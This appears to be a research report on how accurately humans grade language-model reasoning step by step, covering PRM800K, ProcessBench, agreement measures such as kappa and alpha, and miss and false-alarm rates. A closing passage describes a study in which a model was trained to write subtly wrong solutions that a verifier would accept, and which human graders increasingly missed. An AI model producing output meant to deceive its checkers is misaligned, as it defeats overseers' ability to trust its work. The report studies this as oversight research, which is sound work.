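# How accurately people grade reasoning step by step, and where they disagree

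## How people grade reasoning step by step, and how their accuracy is measured

A language model working on a hard problem usually writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers call the written solution a reasoning trace and divide it into steps, each typically a line or a short paragraph. In step-level grading, a person or another model reads the trace in order and judges whether each step is correct. Each judgement is called a step label. Researchers use labels from human graders to train AI systems and to test automatic graders, so mistakes in the labels can harm both the training and the tests.

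Developers use step labels to train process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early PRM trained at OpenAI. After each step, it outputs the probability that the step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If three steps get 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the solution scores about 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. A developer can sample many solutions to the same problem and keep the one with the highest score. With this method, the OpenAI team correctly answered 78% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Their PRM did better than an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether final answers are right.

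Researchers decide by convention where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line. For *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 graded solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the models' own paragraph breaks too irregular to use, with some solutions in fragments and others in long blocks, so they had a language model divide the solutions again. The choice affects every per-step error rate, because a longer step has more room for a mistake.

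### Right answers with wrong steps

Computers can check most final answers cheaply, but people are still paid to read the steps because wrong steps can lead to a right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, catalogued the ways this happens. In one example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, although the method is invalid. In another, a solution finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the answer is still correct because the question asks only for the absolute value. A model may also test a rule on three cases and declare it proved, or divide by x without checking that x is not zero, and still reach the right answer.

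The "miracle steps" of the title are sudden jumps to the right result without a derivation. The model probably recalled many of these results from memory. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

Solutions that reach the correct answer are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is harder. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions with correct final answers, and the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open-weight models of 2024, so the exact figures are dated.

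Much stronger models still make false steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult physics questions. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Their rules were more lenient than Zheng's, since they did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete.

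A wrong final answer is more reliable evidence about the trace than a correct one, because it means that something went wrong in the trace, provided that the answer key is right. Answer keys are sometimes wrong, though. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

### One grading task from PRM800K

PRM800K, the dataset behind the OpenAI model, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Its labelers, who had passed a screening test, saw a problem, its correct final answer and a model's solution split into steps. They labeled each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable in its context, easy to verify and of some use in reaching the solution. A neutral step met the other conditions but made no progress. All other steps were negative, so a true statement could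 be labeled negative if it was unreasonable or too hard to check. In the final scoring, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct.

The researchers gave labelers the final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld a worked solution because they feared it would bias labelers towards one way of solving the problem.

In the main phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the labels, grading stopped at the first negative step. The labeler in effect supplied a first-error label, which is the number of the earliest wrong step or a statement that there is none. Stopping there saves labour, and the labeler doesn't have to decide whether later steps that build on the error are correct. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a solution that calculates x = 2 where x should be 3. Every later line may follow the rules of algebra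 but use the wrong value of x.

The following solution, condensed from one that Lightman and colleagues print, is to this problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? The labels in the table are the ones OpenAI's rules require.

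| Step | What the solution states | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probability is the number of favourable outcomes divided by the number of possible ones. | Neutral |
| 2 | Alice can choose any of 5 balls and Bob any of 6, so there are 30 outcomes. | Positive |
| 3 | The bags match only if Bob returns the colour that Alice gave him. | Positive |
| 4 | There are five colours, so this can happen in 5 ways. | Negative |
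| 5 | The probability is 5/30, or 1/6. | None, because grading has stopped |

Step 4 sounds plausible, but it is wrong. Once Alice has added her ball, Bob's bag contains two balls of that colour, and returning either one makes the bags match again. That gives 10 favourable outcomes out of 30, so the answer is 1/3. The OpenAI team's PRM failed to catch the mistake. The line between neutral and positive can also be unclear. In step 1, for example, a labeler could fairly argue that recalling the definition is progress.

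A labeler who accepts step 4 commits a miss, which means labeling a wrong step correct. Another labeler might see that 1/6 is not the given answer, get suspicious too early and reject step 2. That is a false alarm, which means labeling a correct step wrong. Under the stopping rule, this false alarm also leaves the real error unrecorded, because the labeler never reaches step 4.

To get the most from expensive labour, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions for PRM800K that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the dataset is not a random sample of what models write. Only about 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer. A labeler who compared the last line with the given answer therefore usually knew that there was an error and only had to find it. Deciding whether a solution contains any error at all is a different and probably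 harder task, and PRM800K provides comparatively little evidence about flawed solutions with correct answers.

Later projects changed the task. ProcessBench used graders with doctoral-level training, let them consult a reference solution, and required at least three of them to agree on each label. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult open-ended mathematics, graders worked with official solutions, and each annotation then went through three rounds of review. The process took more than 500 hours of human work.

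### Error rates and agreement

Two numbers describe how accurate a single grader is:

miss rate = wrong steps that the grader labels correct ÷ all wrong steps

false-alarm rate = correct steps that the grader labels wrong ÷ all correct steps

Both require someone to know which steps are really wrong. Researchers therefore fix some labels in advance, called gold labels, and compare the grader with those. Where no gold labels exist, they usually report how far graders agree with one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement:

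percent agreement = steps to which both graders give the same label ÷ all steps that both have labelled

When errors are rare, percent agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a text with 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to a phrase type that annotators have to find. Two annotators could each mark 200 items, with none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

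Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by subtracting the agreement that the graders' labelling rates would produce on their own. The most familiar version is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, written as a proportion, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the first grader flags a share f of all steps as wrong and the second flags a share g, then pₑ = f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

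Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders and allows missing labels, so it suits large projects where each person grades only part of the data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the paper's smallest example, two observers agree on the yes-or-no labels of six out of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

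Artstein reports that computational linguists commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes accept lower ones. These thresholds are somewhat suspect because kappa depends on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

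### A worked example

Step grading often resembles the case of the dogs, since most steps in most solutions are fine. Take 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong. A grader catches 70% of the wrong steps and falsely flags 3% of the correct ones. (These are round figures for illustration, not measurements.)

The grader finds 35 of the 50 errors and misses 15, a miss rate of 30%. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 950 correct steps, or 28.5 on average, so about 45% of its 63.5 flags are false. A false-alarm rate of 3% produces this many false flags because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these mistakes. The grader labels 95.7% of the steps correctly, but someone who approved every step without reading would score 95%.

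If a second grader has the same two rates, and the two graders' mistakes are independent given the truth about each step, the expected counts are:

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag the step | 24.5 | 0.9 | 25.4 |
| Only one flags it | 21.0 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Neither flags it | 4.5 | 893.9 | 898.4 |

The graders give the same label to about 924 steps, which is 92% agreement. But each grader flags only 6.35% of all steps, so they would agree on about 88% of steps by chance (0.0635² + 0.9365²). Kappa is therefore (0.924 − 0.881) ÷ (1 − 0.881), or about 0.36, and Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same. Both 92% and 0.36 are correct, but each alone would give a reader a very different impression of the labels.

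It helps to report agreement on each label separately, as Kowalska and colleagues recommend. For flags, agreement is twice the number of steps that both graders flag, divided by their combined number of flags. Here it is 40%, compared with 96% for approvals. The two graders therefore agree poorly about which steps are wrong, although finding those steps is the reason for grading.

These figures also depend on what share of the steps are wrong. In PRM800K about 27% of the labelled steps are wrong, largely because of how the researchers chose them. If the same two graders judged 1,000 steps with that share of errors, only about 10% of each grader's flags would be false. Their percent agreement would fall to 84% and their kappa would rise to 0.53, although neither had become better or worse at grading. Kappas from different datasets therefore can't be compared as if they measured only skill.

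Small error rates per step also add up over a whole solution. A grader with a 3% false-alarm rate will mark at least one step wrong in about 26% of correct ten-step solutions (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Ten steps is a realistic length, since PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few confusing solutions, fewer solutions are affected.

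First-error labels are easy to get wrong for the same reason. Suppose the grader accepts 97% of correct steps and catches 70% of wrong ones, and the first mistake is in step 8. To label the solution correctly, the grader has to accept seven correct steps and then catch the wrong one. The chance of that is 0.97⁷ × 0.70, or about 57%.

### Agreement without accuracy

Graders' mistakes are probably not independent, because people who learned the same mathematics tend to make the same mistakes. The miscount in Alice and Bob's problem is a likely example. If the two graders in the worked example miss exactly the same 15 errors, while their false alarms stay independent, agreement rises to 94% and kappa to 0.54, although neither grader catches any more errors. If they also share their false alarms, kappa reaches its maximum of 1, but they still miss 30% of the errors and 45% of their flags are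 still false.

Artstein calls reliable annotation a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correct annotation. When two graders disagree about whether a step is wrong, one of them must be mistaken, so low agreement is always a bad sign about the labels or the rules. High agreement is weaker evidence, because the graders may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

ProcessBench provides a small, unplanned test of whether experts can agree and still be wrong. In some cases, three experts agreed that every step of a solution was correct although its final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues discarded these solutions, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the olympiad-level problems. A few may reflect errors in the answer key. The low figure is only partly reassuring, because this check can't detect a bad step that all three experts overlook in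 a solution with a correct final answer.

Graders' accuracy can be measured against gold labels, but someone has to make those labels too. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. This further review, called adjudication, determined the label for 42 of the 237 traces, including 16 of the 24 that reached a correct answer despite an error in the reasoning.

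## How often graders agree on step labels

On simple tasks, people with no special training agree almost perfectly about where a solution first goes wrong. On olympiad mathematics and very difficult physics questions, experts often pick different steps, even when they agree that the solution contains an error. Researchers measure agreement in different ways, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable. But agreement also falls as tasks get harder within a single study, where the rules stayed the same.

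### Tasks with clear-cut errors

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest agreement. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains traces that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for simple reasoning tasks. People graded 300 traces for each of four tasks, and 255 of each 300 ended in a wrong answer. The graders had written guidelines but no expertise, and they stopped at the first wrong step. At least three graders read each trace, and the researchers kept the majority label. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.979 for sorting words alphabetically, 0.984 for multi-step arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for keeping track of shuffled objects.

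Recognising the errors in these traces takes attentive reading but little judgement. In one trace the model has to sort four words, and in its fourth step it leaves out "hypochlorite", which reappears in the final answer. Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, so the alphas are close to the best that can be expected of careful lay graders.

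Even here, high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. In the arithmetic task, 255 traces have a wrong final answer, but only 238 have a step that the majority labelled wrong, so the majority accepted every step of at least 17 traces with wrong answers. Some of those answers may be right but in an unexpected format, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly.

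For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of language models on logic puzzles, three people labelled the errors in each reasoning step. The three possible pairs of labellers agreed on 89%, 90% and 93% of the labels. They had instructions to mark an error whenever they were uncertain. A rule like this can raise agreement because everyone resolves doubtful cases the same way, but it may also produce more false alarms.

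Graders can agree on most steps and still disagree about at least one step in many solutions. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) covers questions that require a model to combine several facts. Pairs of annotators agreed on between 95.0% and 99.9% of the various yes-or-no labels, with alphas from 0.726 to 0.990. Yet in 595 responses, or 22.9% of the total, they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step. A single disputed step sent the whole response to another annotator for adjudication.

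Measured agreement also depends on which traces the researchers use. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, two people agreed on where the errors were more than 95% of the time, but they checked traces on which two language models had already agreed about every step. Such traces are probably clearer than average, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would agree on traces where the models disagreed.

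### Grade-school problems with correct answers

Adults can disagree about whether a model's explanation of grade-school arithmetic is sound, even though they find the arithmetic easy. The best early evidence comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), in which Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a PRM before OpenAI built PRM800K. Graders saw a grade-school word problem from the GSM8K dataset, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

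To qualify as graders, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed. Two people graded each solution for a fifth of the training problems, and the researchers removed any grader whose agreement with others was below 75%. This excluded four of the 21 graders and their labels, which made up 21% of the training data. The researchers inspected the disputed cases and found that these four were usually wrong.

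The remaining graders agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Kappa is almost as high as percent agreement here because a solution has many steps, so two people would rarely pick the same one by chance. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is slightly inflated, because they measured it on the same problems they had used to remove unreliable graders.

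Agreement was much lower when the team evaluated its finished models, using only solutions with a correct final answer. Two raters judged whether each whole trace was correct and agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was just 0.34. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the solutions, because a wrong final answer often comes from one obvious mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a correct answer can be subtle. Kappa was also lower partly because "correct" was by far the most common verdict, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

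The published error rates are enough to reconstruct how often the raters agreed about a single model. One model, trained on human-written solutions, had a trace error rate of 11.4%, averaged over the two raters. (The trace error rate is the share of solutions with correct answers that contain a wrong step.) If a trace counts as flawed only when both raters flag it, the rate is 4.8%. If one flag is enough, it is 18.0%. Exactly one rater therefore flagged 13.2% of the traces, and the two agreed on the other 86.8%. If each rater flagged 11.4% of traces, the expected agreement is 0.114² + 0.886², or about 0.798. This gives:

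κ = (0.868 − 0.798) ÷ (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.35

That is very close to the kappa of 0.34 for the whole evaluation. When one rater flagged a trace, the other also flagged it only about 42% of the time.

We can't tell from these figures how many traces were really flawed. Suppose the raters' mistakes were independent. If neither rater ever raised a false alarm, about 27% of the traces were flawed, and each rater caught only about 42% of those. If the raters instead missed nothing, only about 4% of the traces were flawed, and each rater wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound ones. Both accounts fit the published figures exactly. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since Uesato and colleagues considered one of the five flagged solutions they print to be correct.

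The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual rates. The team's best model had a trace error rate of 3.4%, with a range of 0.0% to 6.8%. It had a lower rate than the model with 11.4% whether one rater or both had to flag a trace for it to count as an error. But the lower limit of zero means that the two raters never flagged the same trace from the best model, so every error behind the 3.4% was flagged by only one of them.

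### Three experts on the same solution

The ProcessBench team measured agreement on problems from grade school up to the olympiad level. Its doctoral-level graders, who had passed a proficiency test, worked with reference solutions. Three of them first gave each solution a first-error label independently. If they did not all agree, a fourth and then a fifth grader joined, until three had given the same label. Zheng and colleagues report how many of the solutions they kept needed extra graders:

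| Problem set | Flawed solutions: first three agree | Flawed solutions: five graders needed | Clean solutions: first three agree | Clean solutions: five graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

"Flawed" and "clean" refer to the final label, so a solution whose only error escaped three graders counts as clean.

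Agreement falls with each increase in difficulty, and at every level it is much lower for flawed solutions than for correct ones. This is partly because graders can all see that a solution is wrong and still choose different steps. Harder problems also have longer solutions, which give graders more steps to choose from. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH. Length can't explain the whole decline, because graders agreed more often on flawed solutions in OlympiadBench than on those in Omni-MATH, even though the OlympiadBench solutions are slightly longer, at 8.9 steps.

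The table shows more agreement than there was across all solutions, because it leaves out those on which no three of the five graders agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly all for this reason. The first three graders, who had mathematical training and a reference solution, gave the same label to about 66% of the remaining solutions, but to only about 46% of all solutions.

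### What agreement implies about a single grader

Unanimity among three people is a demanding test, and a rate of 47.8% does not mean that each grader is right only 47.8% of the time. Suppose that every grader has the same chance p of giving the right label for any flawed solution, and that the graders make mistakes independently. All three are then right with probability p³. Whenever all three are right they agree, so p³ can't be higher than the rate of unanimous agreement:

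p³ ≤ 0.478, so p ≤ 0.478^(1/3) ≈ 0.78

Under these assumptions, an individual grader finds the first error in at most about 78% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and about 87% of flawed GSM8K solutions. The limit for correctly judging clean solutions ranges from 93% in Omni-MATH to 99% in GSM8K.

Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Some solutions are harder to grade than others, and graders with similar training may miss the same mistake. Both effects make unanimous agreement more common at a given average accuracy. With a unanimous agreement rate of 47.8%, 78% is therefore still the upper limit on average accuracy, and the actual figure could be lower.

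Discarding disputed solutions could only raise the unanimity rate, because Zheng and colleagues never discarded a solution over disagreement if its first three graders had been unanimous. They do not break down the 30% discard rate by problem set. If 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions were discarded for disagreement, the first three graders agreed on only about 33% of the original set, and the limit for a single grader falls to about 69%.

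Counting the labels directly gives a similar result without assuming that graders make mistakes independently. For 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in the benchmark, all of the first three graders gave the final label. For the 25.6% that needed a fourth grader, two of the first three did. For the 26.6% that needed a fifth, one or two of the first three did, or 1.5 on average if the order of the graders was arbitrary. About 78% of the first three graders' labels therefore matched the final one.

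This count measures how often a grader matched the final label, which may be wrong. The published labels are still probably more accurate than a single grader's, because three people had to choose the same step independently. This check would not catch a mistake that all three made.

### Medicine and physics

Outside mathematics, experts may also disagree about the facts that a step relies on. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models insert errors into chains of medical reasoning, such as a missing safety check or an invented test result. Physicians from large Chinese hospitals then reviewed the chains. The team obtained an additional, independent annotation for 1,000 chains, and the physicians agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

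Percent agreement here is slightly lower than in DeepMind's evaluation, but kappa is twice as high, probably because errors were much more common. About a third of the steps in the altered medical chains contained errors. The physicians were also looking for errors that a model had inserted on purpose, which may be easier to recognise than a model's natural mistakes.

For difficult physics, the clearest figures come from a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues. The lead author first graded nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently graded another 18 traces, three for each of six questions. The rates below are averages over pairs of annotators:

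| What the annotators judged | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 85.9% |
| The exact step of the first error | 43.4% |
| The step of the first error, give or take one | 64.3% |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about where the error is. As with groups of three, the agreement rate for pairs limits how accurate individual graders can be. If two equally good graders make mistakes independently and agree 43.4% of the time, each finds the right step at most about 66% of the time (the square root of 0.434). With only 18 traces, though, a few ambiguous ones could shift this figure considerably.

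Agreement on the first error rises from 43.4% to 64.3% when labels one step apart count as a match, which suggests that some disagreements are minor. Yeadon and colleagues note that graders could often defend either of two adjacent steps as the first error, for instance when one step sets up a calculation badly and the next carries it out. But some of the rise is due to chance. In a trace of twelve steps, a random guess has about a one in twelve chance of hitting a particular step in the middle, and a one in four chance of landing on it or next to it.

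In the pilot, annotators also rated how coherent each trace was and labeled the type of error it contained. The researchers dropped both questions after the pilot because nearly all of the coherence ratings were the same and annotators used only two of the error categories often. They kept the first-error label despite the low agreement and planned to settle disputes by adjudication.

In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Two physicists almost never labelled the same trace, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. Yeadon and colleagues instead compared the physicists' labels with those from a debate between two AI models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the traces, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both identified a wrong step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time.

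Picking steps at random would have produced agreement on 15.1% of those traces. Correcting for this the way kappa does gives about 0.43, which is well above chance but far from reliable. The comparison also doesn't show which side was wrong. Although the design was different, the pattern resembles the pilot's, with high agreement on the answer, lower agreement on whether there is an error, and the lowest on where the error is.

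For the hardest mathematical proofs, developers may have graders review each other's work instead of labeling independently. In *Hard2Verify*, 52 annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a response and 63 minutes to review one, and the longest response took up to four hours. The three rounds of review were meant to resolve disagreements. Agreement after such a process would not be comparable with the ProcessBench figures, because seeing an earlier label may influence a reviewer.

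### How reliable are the labels in PRM800K?

PRM800K is the best-known collection of human step labels, but its quality is hard to state in one number. Before the main phase, Lightman and colleagues had every labeler grade 30 quality-control questions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be labeled incorrect. They admitted only labelers who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time.

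This threshold is only the minimum score for admission, though people sometimes take it for the accuracy of the dataset. Most labelers may have scored much higher. The test is also imprecise because it has only 30 questions. If each question counts equally, a labeler who would match 65% of gold labels in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing, and one who would match 85% has a 7% chance of failing.

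The 75% threshold is most naturally read as a share of questions, each of which is a whole solution. A labeler who has a 96.5% chance of grading each step correctly, independent of the other steps, will grade every step of an eight-step solution correctly about 75% of the time. The threshold therefore doesn't imply that a quarter of the 800,000 step labels might be wrong.

After the screening test, the researchers continued to check quality by randomly mixing 10 to 20 additional gold questions into the ordinary work in each of the main phase's ten rounds. They removed labelers whose quality had dropped too far and used common mistakes to prepare training material. These measures probably made the final labels better than the minimum score suggests. But the researchers were checking whether labelers consistently marked the known wrong steps, so the tests provide less evidence about how often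 labelers marked errors in solutions that had none. Gold questions may also be clearer than the average solution, because the researchers had to be confident of the answer.

The released collection is larger than its name suggests, with 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About a quarter of these labels were not used in training, including those from quality-control questions and from tasks that a labeler could not complete. In describing their quality control, Lightman and colleagues report no rate of agreement between labelers and no error rate for the labels they used in training.

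There seems to be no published study in which experts re-graded a random sample of PRM800K and reported the error rate in full. The closest thing is a brief remark by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *VersaPRM* that the dataset "is estimated to achieve around 80% accuracy", which they give as context for their own machine-made labels. They checked those labels by reading 90 solutions, and agreed with the automatic labeler on 83% of the solutions it had labeled correct and 70% of those it had labeled flawed. From this they estimated that about 75% of the solutions in their dataset had correct labels.

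The comparison suggests that the 80% for PRM800K also refers to whole solutions. If so, about 98% of step labels would be correct, given about eleven labels per solution and independent errors. If the 80% refers to single steps, the labels are far less accurate. Zeng and colleagues don't describe re-grading PRM800K themselves, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a DeepSeek reasoning model to classify the error in each step that people had labelled negative in PRM800K. This was also a partial check on the human labels. When the model found nothing wrong with a step, they removed it from their training data.

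Such a filter can remove some false alarms, but we can't use it to measure how common they are without knowing how often the model was wrong. A negative label on a step without an error isn't always a mistake either, since OpenAI's rules allowed labelers to reject some true statements. Pala and colleagues accepted all the positive and neutral labels, so their check could not find errors that the human labelers had missed.

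## Which errors graders miss, and which they invent

Disagreement between graders shows that some labels are wrong, but not which ones. To find out, researchers need some independent knowledge of where the errors are. They can plant errors in correct solutions, use solutions whose final answer is wrong, or have other people regrade the same steps.

Researchers who plant an error in a solution know where it is, so they can count how often graders miss it. If the rest of the solution is correct, any other step a grader flags is a false alarm. But a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes naturally.

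Checking step grades against the final answer can't confirm that a grader flagged the right step, because a wrong answer normally shows only that some step failed. It also can't reveal errors that graders missed in solutions that reach the correct answer. Re-grading the steps works on any solution and can expose both missed errors and false alarms, but someone has to decide which grader was right, and a mistake that all the graders share stays hidden.

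No one seems to have published figures for how often people miss each type of error in reasoning that models wrote naturally. The closest available figures are for errors that were planted deliberately.

### A human score on planted errors

For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular kinds of errors. The benchmark's solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. For the human baseline, three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent graded 450 solutions, 50 from each of nine sets. Each volunteer was responsible for three sets. Their overall score was 83.8.

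This number is not the percentage of steps that the volunteers labelled correctly. It is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for accepting correct steps:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1 (wrong steps) + w₂ × F1 (correct steps)

F1 (wrong steps) = 2 × wrong steps flagged ÷ (all steps flagged + all wrong steps)

The F1 score for correct steps uses approvals in place of flags. Graders who make very different errors can get the same total, so the human score can't be converted into a miss rate. If the two weights are equal and 2.1 of every 13.4 steps are wrong, a grader who misses 30% of the wrong steps and flags 4% of the correct ones scores about 84, as does one who misses 10% of the wrong steps and flags 10% of the correct ones.

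The nine sets had these human scores:

| What the solutions contain | Human score |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 80.2 |
| Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 81.7 |
| A statement that contradicts established facts | 84.8 |
| A contradiction between two steps | 85.0 |
| A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 81.3 |
| A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 |
| A missing condition or premise | 81.6 |
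| A statement subtly altered to look correct | 82.1 |
| No error (different correct solutions to one problem) | 96.2 |

The eight sets with planted flaws differ by less than six points. Different people graded different sets, so one slightly more careful volunteer could be enough to explain gaps of this size. The table is therefore weak evidence that people find one kind of error harder than another.

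Some of the gold labels are also debatable. One altered solution correctly reduces a product of cosines to a product of squared sines, then introduces the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. The formula is true, and the next two steps apply it correctly before the first false calculation appears. The gold labels mark the formula and those two steps as wrong too, so a grader who accepted them as true would lose points.

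Song and colleagues had five volunteers check a tenth of the benchmark, and the volunteers judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. Up to 8% may therefore be faulty, so the human score may understate how well the graders did.

### Expert error rates outside mathematics

Separate rates for misses and false alarms are available for experts in other subjects. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argue for both answers to two-choice questions about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Expert reviewers marked every sentence that was illogical, untrue or misleading. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two reviewers objected to it, and as correct if none did. The researchers then measured how well experts reproduced these labels:

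| Subject | Grader | Flawed sentences missed | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | One expert | 18.4% of 196 | 3.6% of 223 |
| Lojban | One expert | 13.3% of 98 | 1.2% of 83 |
| Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 10.3% of 39 | 8.5% of 129 |

These rates are probably too favourable because the researchers left out sentences that only one reviewer had objected to. Those sentences made up 16% to 20% of the total in each subject and were probably the hardest to judge. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in law runs from about 9% to 28%.

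A grader can also flag a flawed sentence for the wrong reason. The legal baseline flagged 81.6% of the flawed sentences, but an AI model that compared the descriptions judged that the baseline had identified the same problem as the reviewers in only 58.7% of all flawed sentences. More than a quarter of the successful flags therefore seem to rest on a different objection. Step labels don't record the grader's reason, so these flags would be scored as correct.

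### Wrong answers that every grader passed

The ProcessBench solutions that three experts passed despite a wrong final answer made up less than 1% of the total. Zheng and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so the experts passed less than about 2% of those with wrong answers.

Even so, the low rate for groups of three is weak evidence about individual graders. If graders made mistakes independently, each could pass up to 27% of such solutions (the cube root of 0.02) and all three would still pass only 2% of them. The individual rate was probably much lower, because the graders had the reference answer and could see that the solution had not reached it.

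Inattention alone is unlikely to explain why three experts passed a solution whose final answer was visibly wrong. Such cases are concentrated in the olympiad-level sets, and Zheng and colleagues connect this with the difficulty of the problems, which can challenge even doctoral students in mathematics. Before the team gave them reference solutions, graders had reported hesitating when they were unsure how to solve a problem.

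The graders may also have made no mistake. The answer key may have been wrong, or the language model that compared final answers with the key may have failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Olympiad answers are often expressions that can be written in several ways. Zheng and colleagues do not say how many cases each explanation covers.

The corresponding share was higher, about 7%, in the much easier arithmetic task that Tyen and colleagues gave to lay graders, and the same doubt about the format of some answers applies.

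### Slips in calculation

The simplest kind of error is a slip, in which the method is right but the arithmetic is wrong. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gives an example in which two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and arrives at $100 per flatmate. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only three gallons and pay $75 each. The wrong quotient is close enough to look right, and every later step follows from it.

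A model wrote this solution after researchers trained it to produce wrong solutions that a smaller model would judge correct. Early in training, its solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to be sound apart from one small flaw. Ten contractors, who had a minute to judge each solution, recognised fewer of the later ones as wrong.

Graders may be more likely to miss an error when the work around it is tidy, but the evidence comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the solutions in order of training over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

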